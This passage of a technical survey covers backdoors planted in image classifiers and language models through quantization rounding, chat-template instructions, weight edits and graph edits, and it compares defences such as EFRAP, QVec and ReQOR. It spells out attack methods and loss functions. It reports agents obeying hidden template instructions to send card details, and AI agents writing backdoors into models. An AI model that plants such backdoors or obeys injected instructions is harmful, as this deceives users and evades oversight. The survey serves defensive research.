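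### Attacks from 2026

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that fine-tuning activates in image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers for later tasks. They cite image attacks of this kind from 2019 and 2022, so the idea was new only for language models. When they applied Gloaguen and colleagues' method to images, it gave the attacker's label to 22% of marked satellite photographs after fine-tuning, compared with 87% for their own method. Their method chooses a trigger pattern that works on several simulated fine-tuned models, then trains the backdoor together with the task the user is likely to want.

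Here the attacker does need to guess the user's task. An attack prepared for photographs of house numbers succeeded 45% of the time when the user trained on similar photographs, but 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits. Six of the seven defences Jin and colleagues tested did not reliably remove the backdoor. One of them, MIMIC, cut the success rate below 4%, but further harmless fine-tuning raised it again to as much as 47%. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five attacked models and cut the success rate to about 2%, but it works only on CLIP, one family of encoders.

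In *All-in-One*, Zhan and colleagues simulated many kinds of model modification at once. At each training step, the attacker makes several altered copies of a language model. One has random noise added to imitate quantization, another has its smallest weights set to zero, and a third skips whole layers. A fourth imitates merging, in which a user averages the weights of two fine-tuned models. The attacker trains the copies to misbehave and the original to behave well.

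Across four models, three behaviours and thirteen methods of quantization, pruning and merging, the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 cases. That is a low threshold, and some common choices fell below it. The Llama 3.1 model prepared to answer harmful requests complied with only 11% of them in the Q4_K_M format. But a Llama model prepared for advertising misbehaved in at least 96% of replies under five compression methods that the attacker had not simulated. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general sensitivity to changes in its weights. In a preliminary experiment, even harmless fine-tuning could trigger the malicious behaviour. A tester could probably expose it by adding noise to the weights, since the attacker trained the model to misbehave when its weights are noisy.

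### Activation without a secret phrase

To use an ordinary backdoor, an attacker must get a trigger into the input of a running system. In most of these language-model attacks, an honest user unknowingly activates the backdoor by pruning, quantizing or fine-tuning the model. Dardini and colleagues stress that with quantization, the attacker never has to alter a prompt. The attack can therefore affect systems the attacker has no access to, such as a chatbot on a company's internal network.

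If pruning or fine-tuning alone activates the malicious behaviour, the attacker cannot control who sees it. It appears for everyone who uses the changed model, including anyone who tests it before release. An attacker can avoid this by also requiring a keyword. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a Llama model to advertise only after fine-tuning and only when the request contained the word "sudo". After fine-tuning, the model named McDonald's in 40% to 68% of replies to requests with the keyword and at most 0.4% of replies to those without it. A user who tested the fine-tuned model on ordinary requests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, but the attacker would again need a way to get the keyword into requests.

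## When the party that quantizes or converts the model is the attacker

An attacker who makes the file that people run doesn't need to alter the original model, so tests of the published weights will find nothing. Third parties usually make the GGUF versions of published models. In April 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized distributions on the site. These figures count files rather than downloads, so they don't show how many people run third-party copies.

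### Choosing which way each weight rounds

Simple quantization rounds each weight to the nearest level, but the software could also round it the other way:

ŵ = s × (floor(w / s) + r)

Here floor drops the fraction, and r is 0 to round down or 1 to round up. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.304 becomes either 0.181 or 0.363. At 8 bits it becomes 0.30 or 0.31. Code that chooses r for millions of weights can therefore change a model considerably, and much more at 4 bits than at 8. A legitimate method called AdaRound also chooses r, to preserve accuracy, so such choices are not suspicious in themselves.

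QuRA, the rounding attack by Chen and colleagues, uses the same freedom to plant a backdoor. In a first experiment, they chose the directions in each layer to minimise this quantity:

‖WX − ŴX‖² − α × ‖WXₜ − ŴXₜ‖²

W and Ŵ are the layer's weights before and after rounding. X holds the layer's inputs for ordinary sample images, and Xₜ holds its inputs for the same images with a white patch added. The first term measures how much rounding changes the layer's outputs on ordinary images, which the attacker wants to keep small. The second measures the change on patched images, which the attacker wants to make large, and α sets how much the second term counts. In a ResNet-18, this attack produced a large accuracy gap between ordinary and patched images at 4 bits and a smaller one at 8 bits.

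This version makes the model misclassify marked images but doesn't control which wrong answer it gives. The full attack first computes a trigger by adjusting the colours of a small patch until the full-precision model's output shifts towards the attacker's label. The tampered code then works through the layers in order. For each weight, it calculates which rounding direction would favour the attacker's label on marked images and which would preserve accuracy on ordinary ones. It rounds in that direction if the two agree. When they conflict, it favours the backdoor only for the weights that help the trigger most and harm accuracy least, which in the image tests were 3% of the conflicting weights at 4 bits and 20% at 8 bits. It rounds the remaining weights to compensate, keeping the layer's outputs on ordinary images close to the originals.

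The software finishes one layer before it starts the next, so the response to the trigger can grow gradually through the network. In the last layer, the code minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = A + B + 0.01 × P

A is the change in the layer's outputs on ordinary images, and B is the cross-entropy of the attacker's label on marked images. P is a penalty that pushes each weight towards a definite choice between rounding up and rounding down. Earlier layers use only A and P.

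The table gives attack success rates and clean accuracy in percent. Each accuracy column shows the ordinarily quantized model first and the attacked one second. ViT is an image classifier built on the transformer architecture, which language models also use.

| Classifier | Images | Success, 4 bits | Accuracy, 4 bits | Success, 8 bits | Accuracy, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 91.6 / 91.4 | 35.1 | 92.1 / 88.9 |
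| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 96.2 | 66.9 / 65.1 | 70.9 | 70.0 / 58.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 78.5 | 53.0 / 53.4 | 95.3 | 53.4 / 20.5 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 90.3 / 89.7 | 61.3 | 91.1 / 90.5 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 64.1 / 63.2 | 83.6 | 65.4 / 65.0 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 89.9 | 50.2 / 51.1 | 98.5 | 50.7 / 41.1 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 96.4 / 97.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 / 97.2 |
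| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 79.4 / 83.8 | 99.9 | 84.3 / 83.8 |
| ViT | Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 67.5 / 73.2 | 98.1 | 73.7 / 74.7 |

At 4 bits, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in five of the nine image settings and in four of the six text-classification tasks with BERT, an early language model. At 8 bits, some of the high success rates came with a loss of accuracy that users would notice. ResNet-18, for example, lost more than half its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Among the image classifiers, only ViT combined near-perfect success with almost unchanged accuracy at 8 bits, and BERT did so on three of its six tasks. ViT's Tiny ImageNet result overstates the effect of rounding, though, because the computed trigger already fooled the full-precision model 31% of the time.

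The attack depends heavily on that computed trigger. On the 4-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the success rate was 88% with the computed trigger and 3% with a fixed patch of the same size. The code computes the trigger while it quantizes the victim's model, so a dishonest quantization service would have it immediately, but an outsider who had only slipped code into an open-source tool would still need a way to learn it.

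Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for unusually small triggers, flagged seven of the nine attacked image classifiers. When Chen and colleagues changed how the code computed the trigger, the detector flagged none. They suggest that a user who still has the original weights could compare them with the quantized ones and look for suspicious rounding. Counting the weights that weren't rounded to the nearest level would not be enough, because AdaRound produces those too.

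### Why language models needed another method

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *LLMQuA* why QuRA does not carry over directly to large language models. The sample texts that users supply for quantization are few and unrelated to any particular task, so they offer little material for teaching a backdoor. The quantization software handles one layer at a time, which limits the attacker's view of how the whole model represents a text. The software also doesn't compute gradients, which QuRA needs to determine which rounding direction helps the trigger.

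LLMQuA therefore borrows from knowledge editing, which comprises methods for changing what a model associates with a word without retraining the model. The attacker picks a few pairs of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The method alters quantized weights directly so that the model treats the first token in a pair as if it meant the second. It also tunes the quantization settings within each layer to preserve the usual pattern of signals.

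The attack reduced content moderation accuracy by up to 67.91% on samples the model had classified correctly, though typical losses may be much smaller. In a second scenario, the model refused to answer more than 90% of the harmless queries the attacker had targeted. General performance fell only slightly on average. Many of the defences tested either failed to detect the attack reliably or added substantial overhead.

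### A conversion service that its own input could hijack

An attacker can exploit a conversion service even if its operator is honest. Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch model files to Safetensors, a format that holds weights but no executable code. A PyTorch file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, and the converter had to load each file to convert it. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to this kind of attack.

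In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that the hosted service had the same weakness. Its researchers submitted a model containing code that contacted an outside server from the machine running the service. They concluded that the same code could have stolen the credentials of the bot that proposes converted files to model owners, but they did not take the credentials. They also found that tampering with one conversion could affect later ones, though they tested this on an imitation they had built rather than the live service. These experiments support the takeover that HiddenLayer describes, but the researchers did not carry it out in full.

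Such a takeover could have reached many users. Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, and the bot had made 42,657 contributions. HiddenLayer checked the ten most-downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, and found that those that had accepted a change from the bot had a total of more than 16 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer reported no tampering. It warned Hugging Face before publication so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but its report does not state what Hugging Face changed.

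Attackers have since broken into Hugging Face by a similar route. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then obtained credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

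A party that repackages a language model can plant a backdoor without changing any weights. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. The template runs every time someone sends a message. An attacker can add a condition that inserts a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase, and the model then follows the instruction as if it came from whoever set up the system.

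*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The altered template inserted a malicious script when users asked for web pages and did not affect other requests. Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the 4-bit file that people download. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a program for running local models, said that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

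Fogel and colleagues later tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. When a question included the phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. One model, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, answered medicine instead of the priesthood. Without the phrase, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. Results on three of the models varied little across four programs for running them.

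A second instruction made models include a web address chosen by the attacker. It succeeded 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives success rates above 80%, but only the first two forms reached that level.

Agents can do more damage because they act on these instructions. In all four triggered trials, a web-browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model, 69% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate does not seem to reflect deliberate resistance.

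Defences that filter user messages or retrieved documents miss the hidden instruction, because the template adds it separately. Hugging Face's security scans also passed the poisoned files. Someone who reads the template can find the added lines, and comparing it with the developer's original makes that easier. But many organisations customise templates for legitimate reasons, so a simple comparison would produce false alarms. *BadTemplate* (2026) also describes a chat template backdoor that needs no training. Fogel (2026) acknowledges in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that it is unknown how often attackers use such templates.

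### Payloads inside mobile apps

Phone apps often contain a finished model in compiled form, which outsiders can extract. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) unpacked such models and added a small network that recognises a trigger object in the camera's view. When it detects the object, added operations replace the model's output with one the attacker chose. The attack leaves the original weights unchanged and requires none of the original training data.

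The detector was 93.5% accurate on photographs with and without the trigger, taken by 30 volunteers, though the paper reports this figure as the backdoor's "success rate". The detector recognised 89.3% of the red alert icons used as triggers, 73.2% of the face masks and only 58.1% of the handwritten signs. In five standard image classifiers, the added parts reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and increased processing time by less than two milliseconds per image.

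Li and colleagues then tried the attack on 116 Android apps, and 54 still ran normally with the altered model. One was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs, raised no alerts. Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the app checked whether someone had repackaged it. The other 28 came from file formats, inputs or data types that the researchers' software did not support, so an attacker could probably overcome many of them. The attacker would still have to get the altered app or model onto a victim's phone.

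### Editing the finished weights

Someone who re-uploads a model can also change its weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to image classifiers, without further training, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They looked for units that contribute little to ordinary answers, strengthened their response to a trigger and connected them to the attacker's label. Across four image datasets, the backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

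Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence against such edits will exist, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits to avoid it. They compare the problem to finding every piece of malicious code in a program. The analogy does not prove their claim, but their experiments show that defences designed for backdoors planted through training can miss those planted through edits.

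Editing weights by hand required considerable skill, which AI systems can now supply. Language models can inspect another network's weights and change them to meet a goal stated in plain words, a technique called weight-space programming. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tested five language models that had no task data and could not run the network they were editing. Successful backdoors changed as few as six numbers in a small digit classifier and 0.02% of the weights in a Qwen language model. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) also studies backdoors that AI systems write into language models, and notes that existing defences mostly look for odd trigger words or broad changes in behaviour instead of small conditional edits.

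In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the task to agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The targets were five models that interpret images, three for content moderation and two for reading text in pictures. The agents could run these models but not train them. They designed the edits and a trigger, a pattern too faint for people to notice.

The moderation models classified 93% to 100% of the marked unsafe images as safe. The text-reading models output the attacker's answer 78% to 100% of the time. Scores on unmarked images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents changed 0.0003% to 0.023% of the weights, for less than $30 per model. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one attempt before the agent edited anything.

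After quantization, one edited moderation model kept its backdoor at both 4 and 8 bits. Several others lost the backdoor but also stopped working properly on ordinary images. At 4 bits, a QwenGuard model lost its backdoor completely and still agreed with the unedited version on 98% of clean inputs. This result from Dabholkar and colleagues is an exception to their conclusion that quantization either preserves the backdoor or ruins the model. Each of these tests used only 50 samples.

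Dabholkar and colleagues also asked an AI agent to look for tampering by reading the weights alone, without running the model or seeing the original. It flagged every edited model and no clean ones. The edits appeared as unusually large changes in a few layers whose neighbours looked normal. However, the editing agents had been trying to preserve the models' answers, not to hide the edits from someone reading the weights. An attacker who expected such an audit could try to spread the changes more evenly, the kind of adaptation Hong and colleagues had in mind.

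## Removing a quantization-conditioned backdoor

A defender who has the full-precision weights can try to keep a backdoor from activating, even without knowing the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The repairs in the table all need those weights, so they can't help someone who has downloaded only a quantized file. They also assume that the quantization tool is not malicious. EFRAP, QVec and ReQOR are published methods.

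| Repair | What it changes | Data the defender needs | Control over quantization | Tested against an attacker who knows the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Full-precision weights, at random | Test data for choosing the amount | None | No |
| Fine-tuning | Full-precision weights, by further training | Labelled clean data | None | No |
| EFRAP | Direction in which weights round | Unlabelled clean data, 1% of the training set | Must replace the rounding step | Yes |
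| Activation correction | Weights of the quantized model | Unlabelled clean data, 5% of the training set | Must be able to adjust the quantized weights | Yes |
| QVec | Full-precision weights, by a calculated amount | A small validation set | Must run the intended quantizer in advance | Yes |
| ReQOR | Outputs of the quantized model's layers | 50 ordinary prompts | Must run small extra matrices beside the model | No |

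### Adding noise before quantization

The simplest repair is to add a small random number to every weight and then quantize as usual. Range-based attacks, such as the three-stage attack on language models, only work if each weight stays within the range that rounds to its malicious value. Removing the malicious behaviour at full precision can leave weights at the edge of that range. In the earlier 8-bit example, the attacker's software stopped a weight just below 0.305, so adding 0.001 makes it round to 0.31 instead of 0.30.

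Noise also breaks up rounding errors that an attacker has coordinated. Suppose the 8-bit step is 0.01 and the noise is spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005. A weight of 0.304 then rounds to 0.30 60% of the time and to 0.31 40% of the time, which averages 0.304. Across many weights, the errors mostly cancel, so the quantized model behaves more like the full-precision one.

Egashira and colleagues tested this on the Phi-2 model they had prepared to write insecure code. The table gives the percentage of secure completions and the score on HumanEval, the programming test.

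| Standard deviation of the noise | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8 bits | HumanEval, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.0 | 18.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 47.0 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

Noise of 0.001 removed the attack without visibly harming the model, but noise of 0.01 ruined its programming ability. Egashira and colleagues warn that noise may have side effects that benchmarks don't measure.

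Hong and colleagues had found the opposite with image classifiers. They added noise as large as the rounding error to a backdoored ResNet18, and the backdoor still succeeded about 98% of the time after quantization.

The design of the attack explains much of the difference. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* tested noise against both designs on the same classifiers. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, noise of 0.001 cut the success rate of the range-based attack from 97.5% to 6.8%, but Hong and colleagues' attack fell only from 98.2% to 65.3%. A range-based attack prepares the full-precision weights for one particular set of quantized weights, while Hong and colleagues train the backdoor to work at several bit widths, each with different rounding errors, which probably makes it more tolerant of noise too. There are exceptions, since the same amount of noise cut the success rate of their attack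 to 4.9% on Tiny ImageNet at 8 bits.

Noise works less well at 4 bits because the ranges are much wider, so the same noise pushes fewer weights across a boundary. With noise of 0.001, the range-based attack still succeeded between 31% and 83% of the time on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. On MobileNetV2, which had the highest rate, raising the noise to 0.01 cut the attack's success from 83% to 33%, but accuracy fell from 92.9% to 69.8%.

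A defender who doesn't know the attack can't reliably choose how much noise to add. Noise could even activate some backdoors, since the attack in *All-in-One* trains noisy copies of the model to misbehave.

### Fine-tuning the full-precision model

Hong and colleagues removed their own backdoor by fine-tuning the whole model on a small part of the training data. The attack's success rate at 8 bits fell to 11.0%, about chance level. Retraining only the last layer was not enough. They retrained the last layer of a backdoored Tiny ImageNet classifier for CIFAR-10, and the quantized model assigned 70% of images containing the trigger to a single wrong class, though not the one the attacker had chosen.

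Ma and colleagues' two-step attack survives full fine-tuning. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (2024), Li, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on 5% of the clean data before 8-bit quantization. This reduced the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack to 3.1% but left that of the two-step attack at 99.0%. FT-SAM, a stronger form of fine-tuning, reduced the two-step attack's success rate to 6.5% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 96.8% on Tiny ImageNet.

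Li and colleagues suggest that these models already classify ordinary images so well that further training barely changes the weights involved in the backdoor. Quantization then erases any changes that stay within the rounding ranges, much as it did in the language models that recovered unlearned text.

### Rounding some weights the other way

EFRAP, the repair from *Nearest is Not Dearest*, leaves the full-precision weights unchanged but changes how they are rounded. In the earlier 4-bit example, a weight of 0.304 lies about 1.68 steps above zero. Ordinary rounding takes it up to two steps, or 0.363. EFRAP can round it down to one step, or 0.181, which raises the error from 0.059 to 0.123. For a weight of 0.275, near the midpoint between the two steps, rounding down instead of up raises the error by only 0.006, from 0.088 to 0.094.

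Li and colleagues reasoned that weights with large rounding errors give an attacker the most room to encode a backdoor. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 prepared with the two-step attack, they reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. But at 4 bits, this crude version of the defense could severely damage accuracy.

EFRAP therefore chooses the directions by minimising a loss, one layer at a time:

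loss = F + A + P

F favours rounding each weight in the direction opposite to ordinary rounding, in proportion to the weight's rounding error. A is the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after quantization on clean images. P pushes each weight towards a definite choice between rounding up and rounding down. QuRA, an attack that plants a backdoor by choosing how weights are rounded, uses a similar penalty and a similar term to protect accuracy.

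Both main terms are needed. On a 4-bit CIFAR-10 classifier prepared with the two-step attack, F alone cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to 5.7% but also reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 51.5%. With all three terms, the success rate fell to 2.3% and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the backdoor had been using some of the quantized model's limited capacity.

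With EFRAP, attack success rates were between 0.5% and 4.3% across three attacks, two image datasets and both bit widths. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to work even when every weight is rounded in the opposite direction from normal. That backdoor succeeded 98.6% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but only 1.7% of the time under EFRAP, which reverses it for only some weights. The test was fairly mild, because the attacker did not try to simulate which weights EFRAP would choose.

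### Correcting the signals in each layer

Activation correction works on the model after quantization. Li and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much each removal weakened the backdoor. Quantization noticeably shifted the outputs of the units that mattered most to the backdoor, even on clean images, but hardly changed those of unimportant units. A defender can therefore learn something about a backdoor from clean images without ever having seen its trigger.

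The repair feeds the same images through the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer and adjusts the quantized layer's weights until the outputs match. It needs no labels, so it still works if a few of the defender's images contain the backdoor trigger. In one test, such images made the repair faster and more stable because the two versions' outputs differ more on them.

Most defenders have no marked images, so Li and colleagues imitate the signals such images produce. Many image classifiers store the average and spread of each layer's signals during training, and these values partly reflect marked images because the attacker's training data included them. The repair shifts the signals from clean images slightly towards the stored values. For the two-step attack at 8 bits, this reduced the remaining success rate from 2.2% to 1.6% and made it much more consistent between runs.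 Across the same twelve combinations used for EFRAP, the success rate ranged from 0.4% to 2.1%.

An attacker who knows this repair can train the full-precision and quantized layers to produce similar outputs. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time without the repair and 1.7% with it.

### Subtracting the change that quantization makes

QVec, the method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, is simpler. The defender quantizes the model once, measures how much each weight changed, and moves the original weight a little in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

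W′ = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

Q(W) is the quantized version of the weights W, and α sets the size of the correction. In the 4-bit example, quantization raises a weight of 0.304 to 0.363, a change of 0.059. With α = 0.3, QVec lowers the weight to 0.286, which still rounds to 0.363. A weight of 0.280 drops to 0.255, which falls below the rounding boundary at 0.272, so it now rounds to 0.181.

With simple rounding and α = 0.3, the correction changes the rounded value only for weights whose rounding error exceeds about 0.38 of a step. QVec therefore reverses the rounding of the weights with the largest errors, as EFRAP tends to do, but it uses one setting for the whole model and doesn't check each layer's outputs separately.

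The direction of the correction matters as well as its size. Shuffling the corrections among the weights of each layer raised the α that gave the best result from 0.2–0.4 to about 0.8.

The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, on CIFAR-10 after each repair. The noise column uses whichever of three noise levels best balanced security and accuracy, and the QVec column allows the model to lose up to 5% of its accuracy.

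| Classifier | Attack | Bits | No repair | Noise | EFRAP | Activation correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Range-based | 8 | 97.0 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| VGG13 | Range-based | 4 | 96.6 | 17.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| VGG13 | Hong and colleagues | 8 | 96.6 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| VGG13 | Hong and colleagues | 4 | 96.6 | 77.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | Range-based | 8 | 97.3 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
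| MobileNetV2 | Range-based | 4 | 97.3 | 32.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues | 8 | 96.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | Hong and colleagues | 4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 11.1 |

The paper's figures for QVec are more mixed than its claim that the method consistently brings attack success close to zero. At 4 bits, against Hong and colleagues' attack on MobileNetV2, the success rate is 93.3% with noise, 11.1% with QVec and 1.5% with EFRAP. EFRAP fails badly on the 8-bit VGG13, where QVec does very well. No repair is best everywhere, but all three specialised methods clearly beat noise in most comparisons.

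Choosing α is difficult in practice. The published procedure picks the value that gives the lowest attack success among those that preserve accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success.

The researchers also tested QVec against an attacker who expects it and plants outliers in every layer. The outliers hurt the attack by cutting the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier from 90.2% to 61.2%, and QVec still reduced the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0%. In the language model Gemma-2b, the outliers did little damage to general ability, but QVec reduced the share of replies mentioning McDonald's from 89.7% to 0.3%.

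### Repairing a language model without knowing the attack

ReQOR leaves the quantized weights in place and adds a correction to each layer's output. The defender has the quantized model generate up to 16 tokens for each of 50 ordinary prompts. At every layer, the software feeds the input from the quantized model to both the quantized layer and its full-precision counterpart. Because both receive the same input, any difference between their outputs comes from that layer's rounding, not from errors in earlier layers.

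These differences tend to follow a few dominant patterns. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and on three prompts the differences are (0.30, 0.01), (0.28, −0.01) and (0.33, 0.00). Restoring only the first output removes almost all the error. Real layers have thousands of outputs, and a pattern usually combines many of them, so ReQOR uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions that account for most of the variation. It restores the full-precision result along those directions:

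repaired output = quantized output + P × (full-precision output − quantized output)

P keeps only the chosen directions. The software can store the whole correction as two small matrices for each layer, so the full-precision model isn't needed once the repair is ready.

*ReQOR* compares repairs on four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and three range-based attacks. One of the repairs, QuantGuard, optimizes a language model's rounding directions using 1,000 ordinary samples. The table below shows the lowest and highest success rates, in percent, across models and attacks, each averaged over 8-bit, NF4 and FP4 quantization. The MMLU column shows the change in score on a general-knowledge test, in percentage points, from the unrepaired quantized model. The last column covers the separate attack that uses outliers to switch off a safeguard.

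| Repair | McDonald's | Refusals | Harmful requests | Change in MMLU | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0–99.3 | 10.9–100 | 78.0–91.7 | – | 68.2 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0–0.5 | 0–10.9 | 0–5.6 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0 | 0–4.4 | 0–6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| QuantGuard | 0–0.9 | 0–2.0 | 0–63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0–2.2 | 0–11.8 | 0–9.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
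| ReQOR, all directions | 0–1.3 | 0–11.3 | 0–4.4 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

A well-chosen amount of noise is about as effective as ReQOR against range-based attacks, though it preserves less of the model's general ability. With a tenth of that noise, attacks still succeeded up to 47.6% of the time, and ten times as much noise severely damaged the models.

The methods differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. In the earlier example, an outlier of 12.7 widened the 4-bit step to about 1.8, so a weight of 0.304 rounded to zero. QVec with α = 0.3 raises that weight to 0.395, which still rounds to zero. Rounding it up instead doesn't help either, because the next available value is about 1.8. ReQOR can restore the missing signal because its correction lies outside the quantized weights.

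The extra matrices increased the quantized models' average memory use from 2.81 gigabytes to 2.90 with 32 directions restored and to 4.90 with all of them. Restoring every direction loses much of the memory saved by quantization. It is rarely necessary, since restoring a single direction per layer reduced attack success to zero in three representative cases. Restoring 32 random directions left attack success between 12% and 85%.

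*ReQOR* acknowledges that nobody has tested an attack trained to keep the harmful differences small on ordinary prompts. A backdoor that needs both quantization and a secret phrase, like those planted in tool-calling agents, might already keep them small. The attacks in the comparison misbehave without a phrase, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Why detectors fail on quantized models

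A defender might want to check a model for a backdoor before repairing it. Pandey and Ye tried five detectors on 8-bit image classifiers and all of them failed, but four had also missed the same ordinary backdoor at full precision. Only Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, failed because of quantization.

On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the smallest trigger that Neural Cleanse found for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across classes. On the 8-bit model, it found a size of 27.9 for every class, so no class stood out. Neural Cleanse adjusts a candidate trigger in small steps, following the gradient of the model's error. Pandey and Ye argue that rounding makes the error flat in some places and jump suddenly in others, so the gradient is little help in the search.

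They recommend running detectors before quantization. That makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, but a quantization-conditioned one is still inactive at that point.

Pandey and Ye's 4-bit results suggest a way around the problem. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier at 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding is much coarser than 8-bit rounding. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%. They had only simulated the 4-bit format, by rounding the weights and then computing with them as floating-point numbers, which keeps gradients available. The 8-bit failure may therefore come more from the way quantized software computes than from the rounded weights. A tester could convert a quantized model's weights back to floating-point numbers and run the detector on that copy. A backdoor activated by weight rounding should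 still be active in the copy.

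## Backdoors written into the computational graph

Someone who converts or repackages a model can leave every weight unchanged and edit the list of operations instead. The payload attack on phone apps did this by adding a small network trained to recognise the trigger. Later attacks don't need a trained detector, because a few ordinary operations can recognise a pattern and switch the output.

### A graph is a program

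Most operations in a computational graph multiply and add. The standard formats also include operations that compare two numbers, take a maximum or choose between two values. Together, these can implement an "if" statement, so a file can contain conditional instructions without containing executable code.

Suppose a classifier gives each photograph one score for "stop sign" and another for "speed limit", and the higher score wins. An attacker adds a detector, a comparison and a selection. The detector measures how far a few corner pixels are from a chosen pattern. The comparison sets a switch, g, to 1 if the distance is below 0.1 and to 0 otherwise. The selection then computes the final scores:

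output = (1 − g) × original scores + g × fixed scores

| | Ordinary photograph | Photograph with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pattern | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| Switch g | 0 | 1 |
| Original scores (stop, speed limit) | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Attacker's fixed scores | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Final scores | 6, 1 | 0, 10 |
| Label | Stop sign | Speed limit |

The original part of the network classifies both photographs correctly, but the added operations discard its output when the pattern is present. The output for every photograph without the pattern is unchanged, so clean accuracy stays the same. The attacker has added a few constants without changing any learned weights, so anyone who compares only the weights with the publisher's will find that they match.

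### Designs that survive retraining

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor built into the design of the network. The attacker publishes the code that defines a network, and the victim discards any supplied weights and trains it from scratch. An extra connection might not attract attention, because people often copy such code from the internet and versions of the same well-known network already differ in small ways.

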